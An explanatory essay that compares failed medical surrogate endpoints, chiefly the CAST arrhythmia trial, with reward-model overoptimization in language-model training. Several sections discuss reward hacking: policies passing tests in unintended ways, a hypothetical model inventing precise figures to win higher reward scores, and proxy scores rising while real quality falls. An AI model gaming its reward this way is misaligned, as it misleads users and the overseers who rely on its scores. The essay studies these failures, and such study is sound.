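# What medical surrogate failures teach about optimizing learned proxies in machine learning

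## Stand-in measures in drug trials and in model training

The results people most want from a medicine or a computer system are often slow or expensive to measure, so they measure something easier to measure instead. A doctor trying to prevent a stroke monitors the patient's blood pressure, and an engineer who wants a chatbot to give good answers monitors the scores that another program assigns to them. This substitute is called a proxy. The result it stands in for is the target outcome, such as survival, how a patient feels, or the quality of a model's answer.

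Drug researchers have used proxies for decades, and some of those proxies have misled them badly. Developers of machine-learning systems rely on proxies even more, because they train models directly to raise the proxy's value. The medical failures may hold lessons for training, but only where their causes also apply there, and those causes vary from case to case.

### Trials and their endpoints

In a randomized controlled trial, investigators randomly assign patients to two or more groups, called arms. One arm receives the drug, and another usually receives a placebo, an inert copy, on top of ordinary care. Because assignment is random, the arms should be alike apart from the drug, and a difference between them at the end reflects either the drug or luck. The comparison arm is essential because patients get better or worse over a few months even without the drug.

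An endpoint is the quantity that investigators compare between a trial's arms. The usual US definitions come from the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary by the Biomarker Working Group of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the country's drug regulator, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A proper endpoint definition typically states what investigators assess, when, and with which tool.

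The primary endpoint is the one result that investigators design and size the trial to test. Secondary endpoints are further results that they also report. These carry less weight because the more results investigators examine, the more likely they are to find a good one by luck. If they make twenty independent comparisons of a useless drug, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 64%. Investigators guard against this by prespecification, which means fixing the measure, the analysis and the criterion of success before anyone sees the results.

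The target outcome itself is the natural choice of primary endpoint, but it is often impractical. *Redefining endpoints in heart failure clinical trials* (Alawoad, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the events a trial counts must be frequent enough for the trial to be feasible. As a rough calculation, suppose a drug prevents a quarter of deaths. If 20% of untreated patients die during the trial, investigators need about 900 patients per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If only 2% die, they need nearly 11,000.

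Early heart failure trials counted deaths from any cause. As treatment improved and fewer patients died, investigators moved to composite endpoints, most often cardiovascular death or hospital admission for heart failure. A composite yields more events but is harder to interpret. In two recent trials that Alawoad and colleagues discuss, a fall in hospital admissions accounted for most of the result, and there was no significant effect on deaths.

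A surrogate endpoint substitutes for a direct measure of how a patient feels, functions or survives. Investigators use it because they expect it to predict benefit or harm. Blood pressure and the amount of HIV in the blood are two examples. Surrogates save time because a laboratory value can change in weeks, while a difference in survival may take years to appear. Between 2010 and 2012, the FDA approved 45% of new drugs on the basis of a surrogate endpoint.

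The FDA grades surrogates by the evidence behind them. For a validated surrogate, clinical data show that an effect on the surrogate predicts a specific benefit, and a company can win approval without a further study of that benefit. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong biological or epidemiological rationale but lacks those data. It can support accelerated approval, which lets the company sell the drug while it runs a trial to confirm the benefit. A candidate surrogate is still under evaluation. Validation requires data about *effects* because a measure can correlate with good outcomes across patients and still mislead about a drug. In the CAST trial, for example, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats increased deaths.

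### From a sensor to a claimed benefit

A digital endpoint is a trial measure, such as daily active minutes or coughs per hour, that an algorithm computes from sensor data or recordings. Researchers then use this number to make a claim about the patient.

*Effect of Dapagliflozin on Accelerometer-Based Measures of Physical Activity* (Docherty, Buendia Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports a voluntary substudy of the DETERMINE trials, which tested the drug dapagliflozin in people with heart failure. Patients wore a motion sensor at the waist. It recorded acceleration in three directions 100 times a second, and software converted the signal into steps and other measures of activity. Recordings counted only if the patient wore the sensor for at least ten hours between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. on at least three days out of seven. The resulting number was the change in daily steps between the start of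 the trial and week 16. People then infer that patients who take more steps are functioning better.

Any of these links can fail. *Non-Invasive Wearable Technology to Predict Heart Failure Decompensation* (Devin, Powell and colleagues, 2025) reviews comparisons of step counters with hand counts, which found that accuracy varied with the device and with walking speed. Wrist devices can register arm movements as steps. Waist devices are less prone to this, but people take them off to shower or sleep and forget to put them back on. A later link can fail when arthritis, depression or bad weather lowers a person's step count with no change in the heart. The FDA-NIH glossary has separate terms for the two checks needed here. Analytical validation tests whether the instrument performs well technically, and clinical validation tests whether its output identifies or predicts the thing of interest.

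In DETERMINE, dapagliflozin raised daily steps by 778 relative to placebo (95% confidence interval 240 to 1,315). Most of the difference came from a decline in the placebo group, whose average fell by 846 steps a day while the dapagliflozin group's rose by 88. (The estimate of 778 differs from the simple gap because it adjusts for differences between the groups at the start.) The drug did not detectably improve how far patients could walk in six minutes, a standard test of physical capacity. The pooled difference was 2.5 metres, with an interval from −3.5 to 8.4.

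Docherty and colleagues lean towards the view that the sensor detected a benefit that the walk test missed. They argue that six minutes of walking demands close to maximal effort from many of these patients, and that a modest rise in everyday activity may be too little to improve their capacity for such effort. The WATCHFUL trial fits this reading. Its coaching programme got heart failure patients to take 1,420 more steps a day, but their six-minute distance did not clearly change either.

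There are also good reasons to doubt the step count. Only 211 of the 817 patients (26%) supplied usable data at both time points. Randomisation balanced the two full arms, but it does not ensure balance among the quarter of patients who wore the device long enough. The investigators had not prespecified the analysis. Three of the six sensor measures showed no difference between the groups, and at week 8 none of the six showed a difference. The walk test can also detect an effect of this drug. In the PRESERVED-HF trial, published as *The SGLT2 inhibitor dapagliflozin in heart failure with preserved ejection fraction*, patients on dapagliflozin gained 20.1 metres over placebo (interval 5.6 to 34.7), although this was a secondary endpoint and the patients could walk much less far at the start.

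The disagreement alone does not show which measure is wrong. Luck or the missing data could explain it. Both measures could also be right, one about what patients do in a normal day and the other about what they can do when pushed. Deciding would take evidence from outside both measures, such as whether the patients whose step counts held up also stayed out of hospital. That would be independent outcome validation, which means checking a proxy against the target outcome with evidence that neither the proxy nor the party under judgment produced. Docherty and colleagues could not attempt it because the trials were short and too few patients had events such as hospital admission.

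### Learning from human feedback

Developers of language models also have a measurement problem. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, and paying people to grade every answer a model produces during training would cost too much. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the four-step method developers adopted in response.

The method begins with people comparing two outputs for the same request and choosing the better one, which is easier than scoring each out of ten.

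Next, developers fit a reward model, a second model that reads an output and returns a single score. They adjust it until its scores account for the choices people made. The standard assumption, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, is that the chance of people preferring output A to output B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

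Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. This step loses a good deal of information. According to *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on the subject, preferences drift, depend on framing and cover many qualities at once, and the reward model has to compress helpfulness, honesty and the rest into one number.

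In the third step, the model being trained, called the policy, produces outputs, and the reward model scores them in place of people. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely, and the cycle repeats many times. Optimization pressure means how far this process has pushed the policy toward high scores.

The fourth step runs alongside the third. Developers subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, usually a copy of the same model from before this stage of training. They measure this movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which reflects how much more probable the policy's present outputs are now than they were at the start. KL divergence is not strictly a distance, since measuring from the old policy to the new one gives a different value from measuring the reverse. Lambert's *Lecture 10* informally describes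 it as the optimization distance spent.

A coefficient, β, sets how heavily that distance counts against the score. The policy that best balances the two is the starting policy with each output's probability multiplied by e^(score/β) and then rescaled so that the total is one. If two outputs were equally likely at the start and one scores a point higher, the higher-scoring output ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1. Choosing a small β therefore means relying heavily on the reward model.

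Developers have since moved away from this textbook form. For reasoning tasks, they often replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, and many recent recipes drop the KL penalty. Lambert cites the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as examples. In TMax, a training recipe for command-line agents, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and they set it to zero. Lambert considers automatic checks much less prone than reward models to overoptimization, the stage at which the proxy score still rises while the target outcome falls. But a passed test is still a proxy for a working program, and a policy can learn to pass tests in ways the test writers did not intend.

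### How the two fields line up

The parts of a drug trial and the parts of this training process can be paired as follows.

| Drug trial | Learning from human feedback |
|---|---|
| Treatment | Training update |
| Surrogate endpoint | Reward model's score |
| Untreated patients | Starting policy |
| Clinical outcome | Real quality of the outputs |

This analogy still needs testing, and two of its rows already look strained. A drug is a fixed molecule, whereas training repeatedly changes the policy to raise the score. The nearest medical equivalent to training is a company that screens many compounds and keeps the ones that moved the surrogate most. The bottom row is weaker still, because investigators can count deaths and agree on the count, but the real quality of an answer can seldom be measured so definitely. Developers who want to check it often fall back on more human ratings or another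 model's ratings, which are also proxies.

Goodhart's law is the idea that most often links the two fields. Under this law, a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people optimize the measure to reach the goal. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed a narrower version in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

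The simplest way a measure can fail under optimization is selection on error. Choosing the highest scores selects partly for merit and partly for errors that happen to raise the score. If merit and error vary equally and independently, an item that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point better than average. Optimization can also push a system into conditions where nobody has checked whether the measure still tracks the goal, just as a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Someone may raise the measure without advancing the goal, as when a teacher alters grades. Another party may also exploit the measure for its own aims.

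Each of these failures starts with someone selecting or acting based on the measure. Proxies can also fail without that pressure. A wrist sensor that counts arm movements as steps will do so even in a patient who takes no drug, and fixing this requires a better sensor or algorithm, regardless of how hard anyone optimizes for the step count.

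## Heart drugs that suppressed irregular beats and increased deaths

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested a proxy that most cardiologists of the 1980s trusted. A heart attack kills part of the heart muscle, and many survivors then have ventricular premature beats, in which the heart's main pumping chambers contract too early, often without the patient noticing. Survivors with more of these beats died at about four times the rate of other survivors, according to DeMets and Friedman's *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. The beats predicted death independently of how well the heart pumped, so a weak heart did not explain the whole difference.

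Sudden death after a heart attack usually comes from a chaotic rhythm in the same chambers, and an early beat might set one off, so a drug that removed the early beats seemed likely to save lives. Earlier trials had not shown this, but they were too small to settle the question. The FDA had approved two drugs, encainide and flecainide, for serious rhythm disorders, and doctors also prescribed them to people with few or no symptoms. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reported that, when the CAST results came out, manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

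### The trial

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored CAST, and enrolment began in June 1987. According to Wiki Journal Club's *CAST I*, eligible patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, averaged at least six premature beats an hour, and had reduced pumping function. The investigators planned to randomize 4,400 patients, enough for a 90% chance of detecting a 30% fall in sudden deaths.

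Before randomization, every patient went through a run-in period in which doctors tried encainide, flecainide and moricizine in random order, looking for one that cut the patient's premature beats by at least 80%. Everyone knew which drug the patient was taking. The run-in lasted 21 days on average, according to Akiyama, Pawitan and colleagues in *Increased risk of death and cardiac arrest from encainide and flecainide*. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had started it, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). In 1,727 of them (75%), a drug had suppressed the beats enough, and the investigators had randomized these patients either to stay on that drug or to switch to a matching placebo. Patients whose beats fell by less went into a separate substudy, according to Epstein, Bigger and colleagues (1991) in *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (CAST)*. The investigators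 excluded anyone whose rhythm got worse or who could not tolerate the drugs.

The drugs had already suppressed irregular beats, the surrogate, in every patient in the main comparison, so failure to suppress them could not explain a bad result. If suppression prolonged life, it should have done so in these patients.

The final counts below come from the trial's 1991 report in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, whose table DeMets and Friedman reprint. Follow-up averaged ten months.

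| Death or resuscitated cardiac arrest | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 63 | 26 |
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac cause | 17 | 5 |
| Noncardiac cause | 3 | 5 |

Doctors resuscitated eight of these 89 patients, seven on a drug and one on placebo. The other 81 died, 56 on a drug and 25 on placebo. The drugs led to about one extra death or cardiac arrest for every 21 patients treated. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0001).

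The evidence is weaker for flecainide considered on its own. Of the 755 patients on active treatment, 432 took encainide and 323 took flecainide. The US label for flecainide, reproduced in the drug database DrugCentral, gives an earlier count of 16 deaths or nonfatal cardiac arrests among 315 patients on flecainide, against 7 among 309 on the matching placebo. A simple comparison of those rates gives a p-value of about 0.06. The case against flecainide therefore depends partly on its similarity to encainide, since both drugs block sodium channels in heart muscle.

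Fainting, heart failure, chest pain and repeat heart attacks were about as common in the drug group as in the placebo group. A doctor following patients on these drugs would have seen fewer premature beats and no rise in complaints. The harm appeared only in the comparison of deaths between the two groups.

The investigators had designed the trial around a one-sided test, which looks only for benefit. Before enrolment began, an independent monitoring board demanded stronger evidence of benefit and added a statistical boundary for harm, although almost nobody expected harm. In September 1988 the board saw 3 sudden deaths on one coded treatment and 19 on the other. It chose not to learn which treatment was which, because 22 events were only about 5% of the number planned for. Late reports from the clinics would have made the count 10 against 22. By April 1989 the results had crossed the boundary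 for harm, and the board stopped both drugs when about 15% of the expected events had been reported.

Moricizine stayed in the trial because few patients had taken it and its early results slightly favoured it. The investigators added a placebo group to the two-week run-in, which had previously lacked one. During the run-in, 17 patients died suddenly on moricizine and 3 on placebo, and the board stopped moricizine too. The main comparison in the first phase had excluded any patients killed by encainide or flecainide during the run-in, and without a placebo group nobody could tell how many there were. The 63 events may well understate the danger of starting these drugs.

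### How the drugs did harm

The 1991 report left the cause of the extra deaths open. The best later clue comes from *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment* (Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues, 1995). Greenberg and colleagues counted the events they took to be signs of ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. These were new or worsening chest pain, nonfatal repeat heart attacks and sudden deaths. The totals were almost the same, 131 on the drugs and 129 on placebo, but 55 patients died in the drug group and 17 in the placebo group. The drugs therefore seem to have made ischaemic episodes more likely to kill, rather than more frequent.

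*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) describes a plausible mechanism for the increase in deaths. Flecainide blocks sodium channels, which slows the electrical signal that spreads across the heart. In muscle short of blood, the signal is already slow and patchy. Slowing it further can let an impulse circle back into tissue that has just recovered and start a lethal rhythm. The drug's main electrical action may therefore have produced both the good surrogate result and the deaths.

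This account is an inference made after the fact, and it assumes that the sudden deaths began with ischaemia. Akiyama and colleagues offer some support. They grouped patients by whether the original heart attack had left a mark called a Q wave on the electrocardiogram. The drugs multiplied the risk of death or cardiac arrest by 8.7 in patients without Q waves, but by only 1.7 in those with them. Karakasis and colleagues interpret the larger figure as a sign of leftover ischaemia. That figure is uncertain, though, because only 1.0% of placebo patients without Q waves, probably about two people, died or had an arrest.

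Even so, the best explanation is that the drugs caused harm through an effect other than suppressing premature beats. The recordings correctly showed that these beats had fallen, and chance is unlikely to explain the increase in deaths. The drugs may also cause this harm only in some patients. Doctors still use flecainide for atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's upper chambers, in people without significant structural heart disease. Karakasis and colleagues argue that doctors have applied CAST's findings too broadly, to patients with stable hearts and a good blood supply. Their evidence is mostly observational and covers carefully selected patients, so it does not show that the drug is safe in those groups.

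### Why correlation was not enough

Premature heartbeats predicted death, but scarred heart muscle with a poor blood supply can cause both. A drug that suppresses the premature beats does not remove the scar.

Across both phases of CAST, patients whose irregular beats were easy to suppress had about a third fewer arrhythmic deaths than patients whose beats were hard to suppress, even after adjustment for other differences between them. Easy suppression was a sign of a healthier heart. Among patients who responded to the drugs, the randomized comparison with placebo showed that continuing the drugs increased deaths. Without a placebo group, someone comparing responders with non-responders would have wrongly concluded that suppression saves lives.

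In 1996 the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets drew the causal arrangements behind failures like this one. A surrogate has its best chance when the disease acts on the outcome through the surrogate, and when the treatment's whole effect on the outcome passes through it as well. They described four ways to depart from that arrangement:

- The surrogate may not be on the causal path at all. Stained fingers go with lung cancer because smoking causes both, and scrubbing the fingers does nothing for the lungs.
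- The disease may do its damage along several paths while the treatment blocks only the one that runs through the surrogate. The surrogate then overstates the benefit.
- The treatment may work along a path that bypasses the surrogate, so that a useful drug looks useless.
- The treatment may have effects of its own, unrelated to the disease process. These can cancel a benefit or turn it into harm.

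Beta blockers, an older class of heart drug, probably bypassed the surrogate. They improved survival in patients with ventricular arrhythmias after a heart attack, and Maloney noted that this appeared to have nothing to do with suppressing premature beats. A company that ranked drugs only by how well they suppressed those beats could have put encainide above a beta blocker.

Encainide and flecainide are examples of treatments with harmful effects of their own. We cannot tell from CAST whether suppressing irregular beats itself helped a little or did nothing, because the trial measured only the drugs' total effect. DeMets and Friedman conclude that suppression "may be important but is clearly not sufficient".

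### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice had given a formal definition of a valid surrogate in 1989. Write A for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome. S is a valid surrogate for Y if a test of whether the treatment affects S is also a valid test of whether it affects Y. Statisticians usually check the definition through four conditions:

1. P(S | A) ≠ P(S). The treatment changes the surrogate.
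2. P(Y | A) ≠ P(Y). The treatment changes the outcome.
3. P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y). The surrogate carries information about the outcome.
4. P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S). Given the surrogate, the outcome is independent of the treatment.

Correlation is relevant only to condition 3. Condition 4 is far more demanding. It requires that, once we know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing which treatment they received doesn't help us predict the outcome. In CAST, patients with two premature beats an hour would need to have the same risk of death whether a drug had lowered their count or it was low without one. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* that this condition rules out any direct effect of the treatment on the outcome, and any effect through an unmeasured variable. They consider the condition more plausible for several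 relevant measurements together than for a single one.

If condition 4 had held in CAST, and if more premature beats had always meant a higher risk of death, then a drug that reduced the beats would have reduced deaths. Deaths went up, so at least one of those assumptions was false.

Investigators can check the condition for a drug only if they have data on the real outcome under that drug, and by then they no longer need the surrogate. For the next drug, they have to assume again that the condition holds.

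### The surrogate paradox

Hua Chen, Zhi Geng and Jinzhu Jia (2007) studied the case in which a treatment improves the surrogate, the surrogate goes with better outcomes, and yet the treatment makes outcomes worse. They called this the surrogate paradox. An invented example shows how little it takes. Let a higher Y be better, let A be 1 for patients who take the drug and 0 for the rest, and let

Y = 2S − 3A.

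The drug raises S by 1. That adds 2 to the outcome by way of the surrogate and takes away 3 by another route, so the net effect is −1. Here are three patients with and without the drug:

| Patient | S without drug | Y without drug | S with drug | Y with drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Third | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

S predicts Y perfectly among the untreated and among the treated, and the correlation across all six results is still 0.66. But the drug leaves every patient one point worse off. The example fails Prentice's fourth condition because, at S = 2, the outcome is 4 for an untreated patient and 1 for a treated one.

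The size of the surrogate effect also matters. With the same side effect, a drug that raised S by 1.5 would have no net effect on patients, and one that raised it by 2 would help them. We can't tell whether a drug that improves the surrogate helps or harms patients unless we also know how large its side effect is.

Tyler VanderWeele (2013) identified two further ways to get the paradox, neither of which needs a direct effect of the drug.

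One is confounding, where something else influences both the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose U measures how healthy a patient's heart was to begin with. Let S = U + A and Y = 3U − S, so that healthier patients have higher values of both, but raising S does harm. If the three patients have U equal to 1, 2 and 3, these equations produce exactly the table above. Data on A, S and Y alone therefore can't distinguish this explanation from the first, even though the two predict opposite results for the next drug. A drug that raised S by 1 with no side effects would improve the outcome by 2 under the first explanation and worsen it by 1 under the second. Randomizing the treatment does not solve this because, as Margueritte and colleagues note, it removes confounding between treatment and outcome, but not between surrogate and outcome.

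The other way arises when the drug raises the surrogate S in patients whom the rise harms, but not in those it would help. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, a one-point rise in S would improve the outcome by 2 in 60 of them, but the drug does not change their S. In the other 40, the drug raises S by 1, which worsens the outcome by 1. Across all 100 patients, the drug raises S by an average of 0.4, and a one-point rise in S would improve the outcome by an average of 0.8, yet the drug worsens the outcome by an average of 0.4.

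Matching the results of a single past trial is weak evidence that a surrogate is reliable. Margueritte and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, any single variable the treatment affects can be rescaled until the treatment's average effect on it equals the average effect on the outcome. In the table, multiplying S by −1 produces an exact match that would be useless for judging another drug.

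### A surrogate that has served well

Surrogates can still be useful, and blood pressure is probably the best-supported example. Dena Ettehad and colleagues pooled 123 randomized trials with more than 600,000 participants in a 2016 *Lancet* meta-analysis. For each 10 mmHg reduction in systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading), major cardiovascular events fell by about 20%, strokes by 27% and deaths from any cause by 13%.

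This evidence is strong because it comes from a variety of treatments. Drugs lower blood pressure in several ways, by widening vessels, removing salt and water, or slowing the heart, and a side effect peculiar to one class could not easily produce the same pattern across all of them. Statisticians call it trial-level surrogacy when effects on the proxy predict effects on the target outcome across many treatments, and there was never evidence of this for premature beats.

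Even blood pressure can be an incomplete measure of a particular drug's effects. In ALLHAT, a large American trial of blood pressure drugs, investigators stopped the doxazosin arm in 2000. Its patients were developing heart failure about twice as often as patients on chlorthalidone, although their systolic pressure differed by only 2 or 3 mmHg. A regulator can reasonably rely on blood pressure to predict that a new drug will prevent strokes and still want a count of other health outcomes.

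### Accuracy on outputs that already exist

Developers commonly test a reward model by setting aside some human comparisons and counting how often it gives the higher score to the output people preferred. The outputs in the test come from models that existed when people made the comparisons. A good result therefore shows that score and quality are correlated among those outputs, much as the evidence before CAST showed that premature beats and deaths were correlated. Training then intervenes to raise the score, and the test doesn't show how the policy will raise it.

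Suppose, as a made-up example, that people prefer answers with precise figures because precise figures in the existing outputs usually come from careful work. Suppose also that one output in 100,000 contains precise figures that the model invented, and that the reward model scores these outputs one point above all others. A test on 5,000 comparisons would probably include none of them, so the reward model could still get a perfect score. With the penalty coefficient β at 0.1, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty makes each of these outputs about 22,000 times as likely relative to the rest, and they make up 18% of what it writes.

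This example differs from CAST in how the surrogate fails. Encainide harmed patients through an effect that the surrogate did not capture, so the same count of premature beats could go with different risks of death with and without the drug. The idealized policy in this example satisfies Prentice's fourth condition for any given request, because the formula changes an output's probability only according to its score. Two outputs with equal scores keep the same relative odds, so outputs at that score are as good on average as before. The policy fails because it relies on higher scores always meaning better outputs, even at scores the starting policy almost never reached. Real training only approximates the formula and can also change which outputs occur at a given score, so it can fail in both ways.

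Either way, drawing more test comparisons from the old outputs would be an inefficient way to find the problem. In the made-up case, a developer would have to read about 100,000 of the starting policy's answers to expect one with invented figures, but only five or six of the trained policy's. The developer would also have to check the figures against something other than the reward model's score.

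## Experiments that optimize a reward model until real quality falls

To find the point at which training starts making answers worse, a developer needs independent ratings of the policy's outputs at many stages, and human ratings are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a reward model in place of human raters. The model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and they treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as the better one.

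Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to serve as proxies. They used 90,000 of those comparisons for training and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

The experiments applied optimization pressure through reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself, and through best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers to each request from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means more pressure.

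One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n at 10, the procedure returned "A sponge". With n at 100, it returned a sentence about a tornado full of debris. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, and the pattern becomes smooth only in averages over many questions. At 30,000 samples, for example, the winning answer to this question was a pothole, which scored well with both models.

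### Where the curves peak

With both methods, the average gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues found simple formulas for the gold score, R, in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. They set the starting policy's average score to zero.

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

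The coefficient a reflects the gold score's gain per unit of distance, and b reflects how quickly that gain shrinks. Both coefficients vary by method and by proxy. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to zero distance, where its slope is infinite.

Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. As an invented example, let a be 1 for both methods, and let b be 0.25 for best-of-n and 0.5 for reinforcement learning.

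| d | KL divergence | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 (peak) | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 0.87 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 4 | 16 | 0.00 | 1.23 |
| 8 | 64 | −8.00 | −0.32 |

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is approximately log n − (n − 1)/n. In this example, the gain therefore peaks at about 147 samples per question and falls to zero at about 24 million.

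Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it by running the experiment up to n = 60,000. It predicted the new gold scores well. Choosing the formula before collecting those scores was a form of prespecification.

Selection on error does not easily explain the fall in real quality. If merit and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, such selection shrinks the gain but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on, though their experiment did not isolate the cause. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. That would be the same kind of failure as the invented figures in the earlier example, but a different kind from CAST.

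### What moved the peak and what did not

Larger proxies were less prone to overoptimization. In the reinforcement learning runs, the same value of *a* fitted every proxy size, while *b* decreased steadily as the proxies grew.

More data also helped, but only past about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times made no difference.

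Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that size had little effect on overoptimization. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. They compared only two sizes, which is too few to establish a trend.

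Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, although using one is common practice. When they added it, the policy reached a higher proxy score at any given KL divergence, but its gold score at that divergence did not measurably improve. The penalty made the policy settle sooner, so its effect was much like stopping training early. The researchers caution that this finding may be sensitive to other training settings. If it holds, developers who use the penalty still need another way to decide where to stop.

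### Proxies that can never mislead

If optimizing a proxy could never lower the true reward, it would not matter when optimization stopped. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out when such a proxy exists. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true reward. A proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward.

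Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it.

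The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic averages 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time averages 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. When policies can randomize between actions in any way, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies with near-maximal proxy scores does not help. Language models choose their words by probability, so the result is a concern for any imperfect reward model.

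For any finite list of policies that do not all behave alike, such as five saved versions of a model, there are always unhackable proxies that differ from the true reward. However, the theorem does not identify a suitable proxy without knowledge of the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of unhackability is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite orders, even if training would never come near those policies. Like Prentice's fourth condition for surrogates, unhackability is a standard that hardly any practical measure could meet. Failing to meet it means there is no guarantee that optimizing the proxy won't lower the true reward, but it does not predict how often that will happen.

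### Correlated at the start, worse at the end

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposed a definition of reward hacking that is closer to how people choose measures. A measure counts as a proxy if its correlation with the true reward, r, is positive across the situations and actions that the starting policy produces. Hacking occurs when optimizing a policy for the proxy leaves it with less true reward than the starting policy had.

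CAST follows the same pattern, with the placebo patients corresponding to the starting policy. Under this definition, a policy whose real quality has fallen from its peak but is still higher than at the start is overoptimized but has not hacked the proxy.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on the true gain. With gains in standard deviations under the starting policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

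Here χ² (chi-squared) is another measure of how far the policy has moved. It takes the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, subtracts one, and averages the result over the new policy's outputs. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio instead. An output that has become a million times as likely therefore counts as about 14 in the KL average and about a million in the χ² average.

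Suppose r is 0.6 and the proxy has gained 2 standard deviations. If χ² is 5, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.35. If χ² is 9, the lower bound is −0.67, so the policy may have become worse.

The formula applies only where the starting policy had some chance of doing whatever the new policy does. In tasks with many steps, it also requires measuring how far the policy has moved in both the situations it reaches and the choices it makes in them. For example, in a simulation of insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes, the true reward reflected the patient's health, while the proxy put the cost of insulin first. On a scale where higher is better, the starting policy scored −72.6, and training on the proxy without a penalty lowered the score to −599. A KL penalty on the individual dosing decisions gave −73.4, no better than the start. Doses that are each only slightly smaller than usual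 can together push blood glucose far outside the healthy range. A χ² penalty on glucose levels and doses together gave −47.6.

For a chatbot that gives one answer per request, the two ways of measuring movement are the same. In the chatbot test by Laidlaw and colleagues, scores from a larger reward model were 16.37 for the starting policy, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with the KL penalty and 16.94 with the χ² penalty. These results are compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty had no real benefit, because Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalized runs with an unpenalized run that had gone far past any peak. An unpenalized run that stopped in time might have done as well.

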